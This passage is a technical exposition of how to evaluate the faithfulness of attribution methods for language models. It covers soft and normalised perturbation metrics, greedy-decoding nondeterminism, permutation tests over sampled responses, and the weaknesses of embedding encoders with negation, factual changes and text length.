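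Let $D(X')$ be the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the model gets the perturbed input $X'$, counted as zero if the probability rises. Let $D_0$ be the fall when every embedding is zero. The formulas of Zhao and Aletras then simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{D_0 - D(X'_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(X'_{\text{remove}})}{D_0}$$

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Suppose the label has a probability of 0.90 with the full input and 0.50 with the zero input, so $D_0$ is 0.40. If the probability is 0.80 after the sufficiency perturbation, Soft-NS is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If it is 0.58 after the comprehensiveness perturbation, Soft-NC is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for sufficiency in the original version by DeYoung and colleagues.

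Soft metrics use the attribution scores themselves as well as their order, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose how many words to remove. Zhao and Aletras tested how often each metric rated a real attribution above random scores for the same input, using five attribution methods on four classification datasets. Soft-NC did so in 52.9 percent of cases, against 39.4 percent for the version that removes whole tokens. The figures for sufficiency were 46.2 and 34.9 percent. The soft versions are better, but chance would give about 50 percent, so even the best of these metrics barely distinguishes real attributions from random ones.

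The method also needs access to the embeddings. The model was not trained on input vectors with a fifth of their entries set to zero either, so soft perturbation may reduce the out-of-distribution problem without removing it.

### From a label to the next token

Zhao and Shan adapted the soft metrics to generated text. They found that the probability of a generated token was too sensitive for them to treat each token as a label. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and almost every perturbation reduced the probability of any particular one to nearly zero, so the drop was about the same whatever they perturbed.

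They therefore compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the full input, $p_i'$ its probability given the perturbed input and $v$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the Hellinger distance is

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{v}\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p_i'}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.6) gives a distance of 0.39. This distance replaces the fall in probability in Soft-NS and Soft-NC.

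For one dataset, Zhao and Shan tested a single target word, such as "Nashville" after a prompt that mentions Tennessee. For the other two, in which the model had to write an explanation or continue a biography, they computed the metrics at every fifth generated token and averaged them. They reported the logarithm of the ratio of each score to the score for random attributions, so a negative number means worse than random.

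ReAGent had the highest average on all three datasets. Its comprehensiveness for the single target word was 5.40, compared with 1.87 for the next best method. On biographies, it scored 1.98, only slightly above LIME's 1.91. Last-layer attention weights had negative average sufficiency on all three datasets.

### Holding the surviving input fixed

The soft metrics have a flaw that could affect all of these comparisons. If an attribution gives every word a high score, the sufficiency test keeps more of the input and the comprehensiveness test removes more of it. The attribution can therefore do well on both tests without identifying the right words.

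*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured this on film reviews with Llama. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, ranking second among eight methods. DeepLIFT, a method that uses gradients, kept 20 words on average and got 0.087. Only Grad-ELLM, a method introduced in the paper that combines gradients with attention, beat random scores, and it kept 62 words.

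The paper's remedy is to rescale the scores of every method until they keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the words. It raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The ranking is the same, but the first method keeps two words on average and the second only 1.2. For a target of one half, the first needs no change ($\alpha = 1$) and the second needs $\alpha = 1/2$, which is a square root. Both then have identical scores and get identical results.

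The evaluator repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. Each point is an average over 15 random perturbations. The perturbation is coarser than in the original soft metrics, because one random draw determines whether a word's entire embedding is kept.

The main experiments compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification and two generation datasets. On film reviews, random scores now came last for sufficiency with both models. Averaged over the datasets, every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but no method was clearly the best.

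The comprehensiveness results were much less favourable to existing methods. On one model, random scores averaged 0.779, ahead of attention weights (0.768) and ReAGent (0.761). On the other, ReAGent got 0.502 and random scores 0.499. ReAGent's strong results in its own evaluation may therefore be partly due to how much input each method removed. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the two evaluations used different models and the newer experiments limited ReAGent to 32 rounds per run to save time.

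Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. On the second model, its lead over DeepLIFT was only 0.003. The first average depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on that model would be 0.55, below the 0.57 for attention weights. The number of layers Grad-ELLM uses was also chosen for each dataset and model by checking which setting scored best, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

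On a set of short film review sentences, most methods beat a random baseline only when more than half of the input was perturbed. The paper suggests that the model may need the surrounding words to do the task, or that the attributions may rank the wrong words highest. ConceptX also beat TokenSHAP only above that level, so neither experiment clearly shows whether a short explanation would be faithful.

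Removing a word from the prompt takes away its content, but it may also shift the model's attention to other words. A second set of experiments isolated the loss of content by freezing the attention weights at their values for the full prompt. With the weights frozen, Grad-ELLM led on comprehensiveness for only one of the two models.

### From a curve to one number

To turn a perturbation curve into one number, DeYoung and colleagues average the drops at a few fixed shares of the input. Edin and colleagues instead remove the words one at a time and average over every step. Researchers call this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

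$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, $f$ the model's output score, and $x \setminus r_{1:i}$ the input without the first $i$ words of the ranking. Removing the most important words first gives comprehensiveness, which should be high. Edin and colleagues remove the least important words first to compute sufficiency, which should be low.

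Two simple models show why the result of a removal test depends on more than the explanation. Each model adds up the weights of four words, and the weights sum to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. For both models, a perfect attribution ranks the words by weight, so the test removes them in the order listed.

| Words removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AOPC |
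|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the first model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Fall in the second model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer words.

How a model combines words matters even more. Edin and colleagues describe a model in which either of two words is enough to produce an effect, so removing one changes nothing. Its best possible AOPC is 0.6. In another model both words are necessary, so removing either destroys the effect, and the worst possible AOPC is 0.65. The least faithful ranking for the second model would therefore outscore the most faithful ranking for the first.

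Trained classifiers vary in the same way. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models by AOPC without accounting for this difference.

Their solution is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could reach for a given model and input, and to place the actual score between them:

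$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In the example with four weights, both perfect attributions now get a comprehensiveness of 1.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, and twelve words can be ordered in 479 million ways. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the best few candidates at each step. Keeping five candidates was enough for most of their datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000.

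They compared rankings before and after normalisation with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For comprehensiveness on the news articles, the correlation was only 0.25 when they ranked models, but 0.90 when they ranked attribution methods within one model. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, it was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Unnormalised scores are thus usually good enough to compare explanations of a single model, but they can be badly misleading about which model's explanations are more faithful.

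Edin and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the argument also applies to generated text. If a model writes much the same response to any prompt, its similarity scores can vary only within a narrow range, so its similarity curve can't be compared directly with another model's. This problem affects ConceptX's lead over TokenSHAP less because Amara and colleagues compared the two methods within each model.

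Normalising similarity scores would take a lot of computation. With five candidates, finding both limits for a 50-word prompt takes about 5 × 50² = 12,500 model runs, and each run would have to produce a whole response rather than the single set of label probabilities a classifier produces.

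## What a single greedy output leaves out

Evaluators decode greedily to avoid the randomness of sampling and to save compute, because each perturbed prompt then needs only one response. But the text shows only which token was most probable at each step, not by how much.

### Small shifts that count and large shifts that don't

In the earlier example about repotting a plant, "Yes" had a probability of 0.51 and "No" 0.49. If deleting "please" swaps these numbers, the greedy response changes from "Yes" to "No", although each probability changes by only 0.02.

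Another user writes, "I'm a beginner. Should I use watercolours or oils?" The model gives "Watercolours" a probability of 0.95 and "Oils" 0.05. Without the first sentence, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. "Watercolours" is still more likely, and if the most likely token also stays the same at every later step, the greedy response doesn't change. The test then records no effect, even though the first sentence cut the probability of "Oils" from 0.45 to 0.05.

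Sampling gives the opposite result. Suppose two sampled responses have a cosine of 0.9 if they recommend the same thing and 0.4 if they don't. The table compares the greedy cosine with the averages over many samples.

| Deleted text | Greedy cosine | Average cosine between two original responses | Average cosine between an original and a perturbed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
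| "I'm a beginner" | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With greedy decoding, an attribution that ranks "please" first gets a high comprehensiveness score, and one that ranks "I'm a beginner" first gets zero. With sampling, only deleting "I'm a beginner" has a visible effect, a drop of 0.18. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities would see the fall from 0.95 to 0.55 directly.

Averaging over many prompts reduces both errors. A deletion that shifts the probabilities a lot will change the most likely token at more positions than one that barely shifts them, and a 100-token response has 100 positions where this can happen. A greedy curve averaged over 1,000 prompts may therefore still rank attribution methods correctly, but the score for a single explanation is much less reliable.

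### Greedy decoding is not fully reproducible

In theory, the same prompt always yields the same greedy response, but in practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 on a computer, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 0.1. In another demonstration, a program added eight numbers in random orders and produced 102 different totals, although the numbers should sum to zero. Even tiny rounding errors can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

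The number format determines how large the errors are. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 7 binary digits after a number's leading digit, while FP16 stores 10 and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The batch size is the number of prompts processed together.

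One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. With BF16, more than 90 percent of its responses to a set of mathematics problems differed between set-ups, compared with 2.2 percent with FP32. On 30 harder contest problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points with BF16 and zero with FP32. The standard deviation of its response length was about 9,200 tokens.

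In one BF16 example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one run. On another run, it gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. The change in rounding lowered the probability of "know" by about three percentage points, more than the whole shift in the plant example.

Reasoning models are an extreme case because their responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. On the same contest problems, the response lengths of the two ordinary chat models had standard deviations of 119 and 211 tokens. Models usually generate even less text in faithfulness tests, so a response has fewer chances to diverge.

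Shorter responses don't remove the problem. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models of up to 12 billion parameters in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware, and between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different text. The output of TinyLlama, a small model, differed on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. Where the outputs diverged, the median gap between the logits of the two leading tokens (the scores that a model converts into probabilities) was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. For problems with matching outputs, the median gap was 5.9, which makes the leading token about 365 times as probable as the next one.

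This affects an embedding comparison more when the meaning changes along with the wording. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same tokens in both formats only 26.2 percent of the time, but its programs got the same test result 97.6 percent of the time. On the school mathematics problems, however, 19 percent of its answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. Many of the differences in wording may have little effect on a sentence encoder's output, but a different answer should change it.

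#### Batching and server load

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in the order of addition to the timing of parallel threads in the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes this explanation. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. They trace the variation to batch size, which changes the order in which the software adds numbers. A commercial service groups requests that arrive together into a batch, so the response to a prompt can depend on how busy the server is.

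An evaluator running an open model can fix the hardware, number format and batch size, after which repeated runs should match. Evaluators cannot control any of these settings when they use a commercial service, as the ConceptX experiment did for GPT-4o mini.

To check for numerical noise, the evaluator can generate the response again at the end of the perturbation curve where the prompt is complete, instead of reusing the original. If the average cosine there is 0.97 rather than 1, differences of a few hundredths elsewhere on the curve may also be noise. Where the service returns probabilities, the evaluator may also be able to identify unstable responses from a single run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation is significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1, so a response with many tokens in the middle range is more likely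 to change.

Full reproducibility is possible but slow. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Another option is software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent for its version, compared with 61.5 percent for the original from Thinking Machines Lab. Neither remedy removes the near-tie in the plant example, where the model would give the same advice every time but still by a margin of 0.02.

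### Comparing sampled responses

The alternative is to sample several responses to each prompt and measure the noise. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar proposed a test of this kind in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and corrected its statistics in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). The test checks whether the responses to a perturbed prompt differ from the original responses more than the original responses differ among themselves.

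The corrected version works as follows:

1. Sample $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to the original prompt and $k$ responses $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ to the perturbed prompt.
2. Embed all of them and compute the cosine $s$ for every pair of original responses. These values form the null distribution $P_0$, which shows how similar responses are when nothing has changed.
3. Compute the cosine for every pair of one original and one perturbed response. These values form $P_1$.
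4. Measure how far apart the two distributions are. This number is the effect size.
5. Shuffle the $2k$ responses into two new groups of $k$, recompute the effect size, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose effect size is at least as large as the real one.

In symbols,

$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}$$

$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1)$$

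The effect size $\omega$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. With logarithms to base 2, $\omega$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $c$ of $B$ random shuffles give an effect size at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+c)/(1+B)$. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real grouping as one of the shuffles, so the p-value is never zero.

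#### A worked example

In the example about watercolours and oils, with $k = 4$, all four original responses recommend watercolours. Without "I'm a beginner", two recommend watercolours and two recommend oils. The cosine is again 0.9 between responses that make the same recommendation and 0.4 between responses that make different ones.

The four original responses form six pairs, each with a cosine of 0.9. Of the 16 pairs that combine an original and a perturbed response, eight have a cosine of 0.9 and eight have 0.4. The effect size is 0.31.

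The eight responses can be split into a first and a second group of four in 70 ways. The effect size reaches 0.31 only if all four responses in the first group recommend watercolours. Six of the eight responses do, so this happens in 15 of the 70 splits, which gives a p-value of 15/70 = 0.21. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect of the deletion is not statistically significant.

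With eight responses to each prompt and the same proportions, the effect size is still 0.31, but the p-value falls to 495/12,870 = 0.04. The test can therefore miss even a large change if there are too few samples. Rauba and colleagues leave the choice of $k$ to the user.

A perturbation curve needs more samples because it involves a separate test at each threshold. With nine independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three even if no deletion has any effect. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here it requires a p-value below 0.05/9, or about 0.006. With four responses to each prompt, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, so no deletion could pass.

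#### Assumptions and results

The 2025 version shuffles whole responses. In the 2024 version, Rauba and colleagues shuffled the similarity scores, which are not independent because each response contributes to several of them. They have since pointed out that this doesn't guarantee a valid test, so the p-values in the earlier paper warrant some caution.

They also assume that the encoder always returns the same vector for the same text, and that it preserves meaning, so that pairs of responses that people judge equally similar are equally far apart as embeddings. The second assumption is demanding, but the p-value remains valid if it fails. If the perturbation has no effect, all $2k$ responses come from the same distribution, so shuffling them is legitimate whatever the encoder does. However, a poor encoder makes the test miss changes in meaning or pick up trivial ones.

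In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put a role such as "Act as a nurse" or "Act as a comedian" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles not to change the responses and four other roles to change them. None of the medical roles had a significant effect with GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but two of the other roles did with GPT-4 and three did with GPT-3.5. With Gemma-2-9B, three medical roles had a significant effect and none of the other roles did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, although an unexpected result could also mean that the test is noisy.

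The effect sizes are hard to interpret by themselves. GPT-4's responses had an effect size of 0.20 for the nurse, which was not significant, and a significant effect size of 0.28 for a conference reviewer. A small sample gives an effect size above zero even if nothing has changed, so 0.20 may mean no effect. The results also depend on the encoder. With OpenAI's ada-002, no medical role had a significant effect, but with each of three other encoders, all eight did. Longer prompts make changes harder to detect, and at 800 and 900 tokens no role had a significant effect.

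Rauba and colleagues did not test attributions. To test faithfulness, an evaluator would also have to compare the effect size for the top-ranked words with a baseline from random words. The Jensen-Shannon divergence isn't ideal for this, because it reaches its maximum as soon as the distributions stop overlapping. If the original responses have cosines of about 0.9 with each other, perturbed responses get an effect size of 1 whether their cosines with the originals are 0.6 or 0.1. The drop in average cosine would distinguish the two cases.

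### Harmless rewordings as the null

A test with enough samples will detect almost any change to a prompt. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered "yes" 87.0 percent of the time without the dots and 94.8 percent of the time with them. With 168,700 answers to each question, the p-value was practically zero, though few users would care about the difference.

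The objection matters less for small samples. A standard power calculation suggests that an evaluator would need about 200 answers to each question to detect a gap of this size reliably, so a test with ten would usually miss it. Still, Rauba and colleagues found in 2024 that 5 to 45 percent of harmless paraphrases had a statistically significant effect, depending on the model, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Some of the excess may come from how they shuffled the scores.

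Acharyya and colleagues change the null hypothesis. They test whether a new prompt gets the same responses as any harmless rewording of the original, rather than the same responses as the original itself. The user writes the set of rewordings, which for the Fisher question included versions with "Professor", with the full first name, and with "worked as a" instead of "was a".

For yes/no answers, the procedure estimates the share of "yes" for $m$ of these rewordings, $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_m$, and for the new prompt, $\hat p'$. It reports a change if the new prompt is far from all of them:

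$$\min_{j} |\hat p_j - \hat p'| > \epsilon$$

Suppose three rewordings get "yes" 87, 91 and 95 percent of the time, and $\epsilon$ is 0.03. A new prompt that gets "yes" 93 percent of the time counts as unchanged because it is 0.02 from the nearest rewording, while one at 70 percent counts as a change because it is 0.17 away. In the real experiment, the procedure mostly stopped reporting the dots as a change. It still detected the switch from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough samples, the switch to "geneticist".

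This remedy is not always appropriate for measuring faithfulness. If two dots raise the share of "yes" by eight percentage points, they influenced the output, and a faithful explanation should give them some credit, even if that looks odd to a user. The rewording null would hide this influence. It suits a narrower claim, such as that the model relied on Fisher's profession and not just on some detail of the wording. It also helps when a perturbation disturbs the text as a side effect. Before attributing a change in the responses to deleted content, an evaluator should check that the deletion changed them more than a harmless edit does.

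### How many responses each design needs

Acharyya and colleagues generated about 20 million answers for their experiment. This cost only around $200 and took around 100 hours on one GPU because each answer was a single word. The smallest number of answers that met their guarantee against false alarms was 2 million. They tested only yes/no answers, and generating paragraphs would cost far more.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to long text with less computation by ranking effect sizes. Suppose the evaluator writes 19 harmless rewordings of a prompt and computes an effect size for each rewording and for the deletion. If the deletion were another harmless edit, it would have the largest of the 20 effect sizes by chance one time in 20, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.05. The table gives the number of responses for one attribution method, nine thresholds and, where the evaluator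 samples, ten responses to each version of the prompt.

| Design | Responses per prompt | Responses for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10,000 |
| Sampled responses | 10 + 90 = 100 | 100,000 |
| Sampled responses with 19 rewordings | 10 + 90 + 190 = 290 | 290,000 |

A random baseline adds 9 responses per prompt with greedy decoding and 90 with sampling. The permutation test adds none, because it reuses the responses the evaluator already has.

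An evaluator who can generate 10,000 responses can test 1,000 prompts greedily or 100 prompts with ten samples each. To compare two attribution methods on average, 1,000 greedy prompts are probably the better choice, since averaging smooths out many accidental flips and a wider range of prompts makes the result more general. To check one explanation of one response, the evaluator needs the ten samples, because a single pair of greedy texts doesn't show whether a deletion mattered or just happened to tip a near-tie.

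## Which encoder is used and what it fails to register

If the encoder gives nearly the same vector to texts that a reader would call different, sampling ten responses instead of one does not help. For example, if a deletion reverses one recommendation in a long answer but the embedding hardly changes, the metric shows almost no effect. The choice of encoder therefore partly determines which explanations look faithful.

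### Where the vector comes from

The evaluator can take the vector from the explained model itself. At every token position, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. Averaging the hidden states $h_t$ over the $T$ tokens of a response gives one vector:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested how much meaning this average carries. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in each of 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, averaged the final-layer hidden states over 128 generated tokens, and checked whether captions of similar-looking images got similar vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average over generated tokens scored 0.410 and the average over prompt tokens scored 0.184. No single token position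 did as well as the full average. But the score covers all the captions together, and most of them describe quite different scenes, so it doesn't show whether the average can separate two responses to almost the same prompt.

The average also depends on the explained model, which computes each hidden state from both the prompt and the response so far. If the evaluator deletes a word from the prompt, the average changes even when the response is identical. That may be useful for studying the model's internal state, but a test of the response would show an effect that is absent from the text. The evaluator can avoid this by feeding both responses back to the model without the prompt.

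The measured distance between a correct and an incorrect response may also depend on what the embedding model has learned about the subject, and this second dependence would be harder to remove. When Wang and colleagues had another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, respond to a caption about Dublin's Poolbeg power station, it placed the station in Canada. They then averaged the hidden states for OLMo3's responses in both OLMo3 and Qwen3. Averaging improved the vectors from OLMo3, but those from Qwen3 got better at first and then worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later tokens conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned.

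A separate sentence encoder such as Sentence-BERT doesn't have the first problem, because its only input is the response, and identical texts get identical vectors. Its developers train it on pairs of texts that should end up close together. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, uses a typical training objective. Let $A$ be a text, $P$ a text that should be close to it, and $s$ the cosine similarity. Training minimises

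$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(s(A,P)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{D}\exp\big(s(A,D)/\lambda\big)}$$

where $D$ runs over $P$ and the texts that should be further away, and $\lambda$ is a small constant, here 0.05. If $P$ has a similarity of 0.9 and the only other text 0.8, the loss is 0.13. If both have 0.9, it is 0.69. The formula rewards the encoder only for differences that separate $P$ from the other texts in the training data. If no training example depends on a negation, the encoder may learn to ignore negations. An evaluator who uses a sentence encoder assumes that its training covered the differences that matter in the test.

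Companies such as OpenAI and Google also sell access to embedding models. Anyone who tests a GPT model with an OpenAI encoder assumes that the two don't share blind spots from common training data, which outsiders can't check. There is little evidence on how well these encoders register changes. *SAGE* (2025) inserted text into documents or removed it, measured how similar each altered document was to its original, and compared that similarity with an expected value of $1 - p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of text inserted or removed. A score of 1 means that the similarities match the expected values perfectly. In one set of results, gemini-embedding-001 scored between 0.70 and 0.72 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large between 0.74 and 0.78. Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct words that two texts have in common, scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

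The expected value favours Jaccard similarity, so this result is less damaging to the commercial encoders than it looks. If someone doubles the length of a document with entirely new words, half of all the distinct words are in both versions, so the Jaccard similarity is about 0.5, which is also what the formula gives for $p = 1$. *SAGE* therefore shows that the commercial encoders don't count words, and evaluators don't want them to.

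### One changed fact in a long response

A simplified calculation shows how little the embedding of the earlier eight-sentence answer about a medicine can move when only the dose changes. Suppose the vector of a text is the average of its $k$ sentence vectors, all of length 1, and any two different sentences have a cosine of $\rho$. If one sentence changes, and its old and new versions have a cosine of $c$, the cosine between the two texts is

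$$1 - \frac{1-c}{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

For a single sentence ($k = 1$), the cosine between the two texts is $c$. With eight sentences, $\rho = 0.5$ and $c = 0.9$, it is 0.997. Even if the new sentence is no closer to the old one than to the rest of the answer ($c = 0.5$), the cosine is still 0.986.

Real encoders process the whole text together instead of averaging separate sentences. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that when a text vector is the average of its sentence vectors, it is further from them the more the sentences differ from each other. The paper reports that the same relation holds for whole texts encoded by a real model, bge-large. The experiment used groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, some consecutive and others chosen at random from the entire collection.

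To measure the effect of a changed fact directly, Adeola had a language model write two versions of each of 8,327 test passages from sources such as encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts. One was a near-copy with a single false detail, such as "beryllium" instead of "magnesium", and the other was a rewrite in a different style that kept all the facts. With an 80-million-parameter encoder, the false near-copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.9919 to the originals, while the faithful rewrites averaged 0.8269. The false near-copy was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was in 99.58 percent of cases.

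The second comparison is harsher than most faithfulness tests because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. Length explains part of the gap between the two versions, which was 0.119 for the least expanded quarter of the rewrites and 0.217 for the most expanded quarter. Length doesn't distort the near-copy result, where one false detail in about 116 words lowered the cosine by 0.008. Those texts were slightly longer than the responses in the ConceptX experiment. If rounding errors alone can bring the cosine between two runs down to 0.97, an evaluator would not notice a drop of 0.008.

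This encoder takes its vector from the last token instead of averaging over all tokens. Adeola chose it because averaging might dilute a small factual change, so the result suggests that avoiding the average isn't enough. Retraining the encoder on such examples helped only partly, raising the share of cases where the faithful rewrite was closer from 0.42 to 29.37 percent. It also made the encoder worse at other distinctions. For pairs of short sentences, the average cosine had been 0.22 higher when one sentence followed from the other than when the two contradicted each other, and retraining reduced this difference to 0.08. Adeola also found pairs of texts that shared many names and got a high similarity, although one text had the relations between those names wrong.

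Most encoders also have an input limit, and software usually discards whatever exceeds it. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) used at most 256 tokens of each text with one of its encoders. Under this limit, two responses with the same first 256 tokens have a cosine of exactly 1, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Greedy decoding makes this more likely because the original and perturbed responses often share an opening. A limit of this size doesn't affect responses capped at 100 tokens, but it can affect long chains of reasoning.

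In Adeola's test, 16.8 percent of the faithful rewrites exceeded the encoder's limit of 1,024 tokens and were truncated. The retrained encoder placed the rewrite closer than the false near-copy in 30.2 percent of cases when the rewrite fitted and in 22.9 percent when it didn't. The truncated rewrites were also the longest, so the difference may not come from truncation alone. An evaluator can avoid truncation by encoding a long response in several pieces.

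### Negation

Adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but can move its vector in the encoder SONAR less than a harmless edit does. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

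Other encoders also have trouble with negation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the encoder GTE-large to compare sentences from a question-answering task. Only the language model's own answer was closer to the reference answer than the negated reference answer was. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose encoders fail a simple comparison test for negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that pairs like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" still get high similarity scores.

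Encoders register negation and contradiction only partly. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models on sentences with controlled edits. Negation misled the models 29.17 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for replacing a word with a more general one. The paper nevertheless describes many models as moderately robust to negation. Before Adeola retrained it, the 80-million-parameter encoder also gave contradictory pairs of short sentences a lower average cosine (0.30) than pairs where one sentence followed logically from the other (0.52). An encoder may therefore register a contradiction between short sentences but miss one in a paragraph.

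When the encoder fails to register a difference in meaning, it skews faithfulness scores in a predictable direction. Suppose a user's question mentions an allergy, and the model advises against a dish because of it. Without the word "allergy", the model recommends the dish but otherwise writes much the same text, so the similarity stays high. As a result, the comprehensiveness score will be too low for an attribution that correctly ranks "allergy" first, and the sufficiency score can be too high for one that misses the word.

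### Length

Liu and Shu found that an encoder's sensitivity to text length can be strong enough to produce a research finding. Liu had earlier measured the average cosine similarity between comments in an online forum for conservatives, and concluded that the comments had become more alike after late 2022, by 0.0081 relative to the earlier trend. The encoder was DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences.

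To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, and computed the average cosine between different comments at each length. They also tested two sentence encoders.

| Encoder | Average cosine at 10 words | Average cosine at 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths, with no steady trend | |

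The comments and their authors were the same at every length, yet DeBERTa's average rose by 0.064, eight times the reported change. BGE's average rose even more in absolute terms, so training an encoder to compare sentences doesn't by itself remove the effect of length. Only mpnet was nearly unaffected.

*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) checked 4,410 examples for correlations between length and the individual numbers in the embedding, and found none strong enough to change the cosine much. This agrees with the mpnet result but not with the other two, so evaluators have to check the encoder they use.

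Length can also lower a similarity score. In Adeola's test, the more a faithful rewrite expanded the original, the further it scored below the near-copies. The score may therefore be too high for two long texts on unrelated subjects and too low for a short text and a long text with the same facts.

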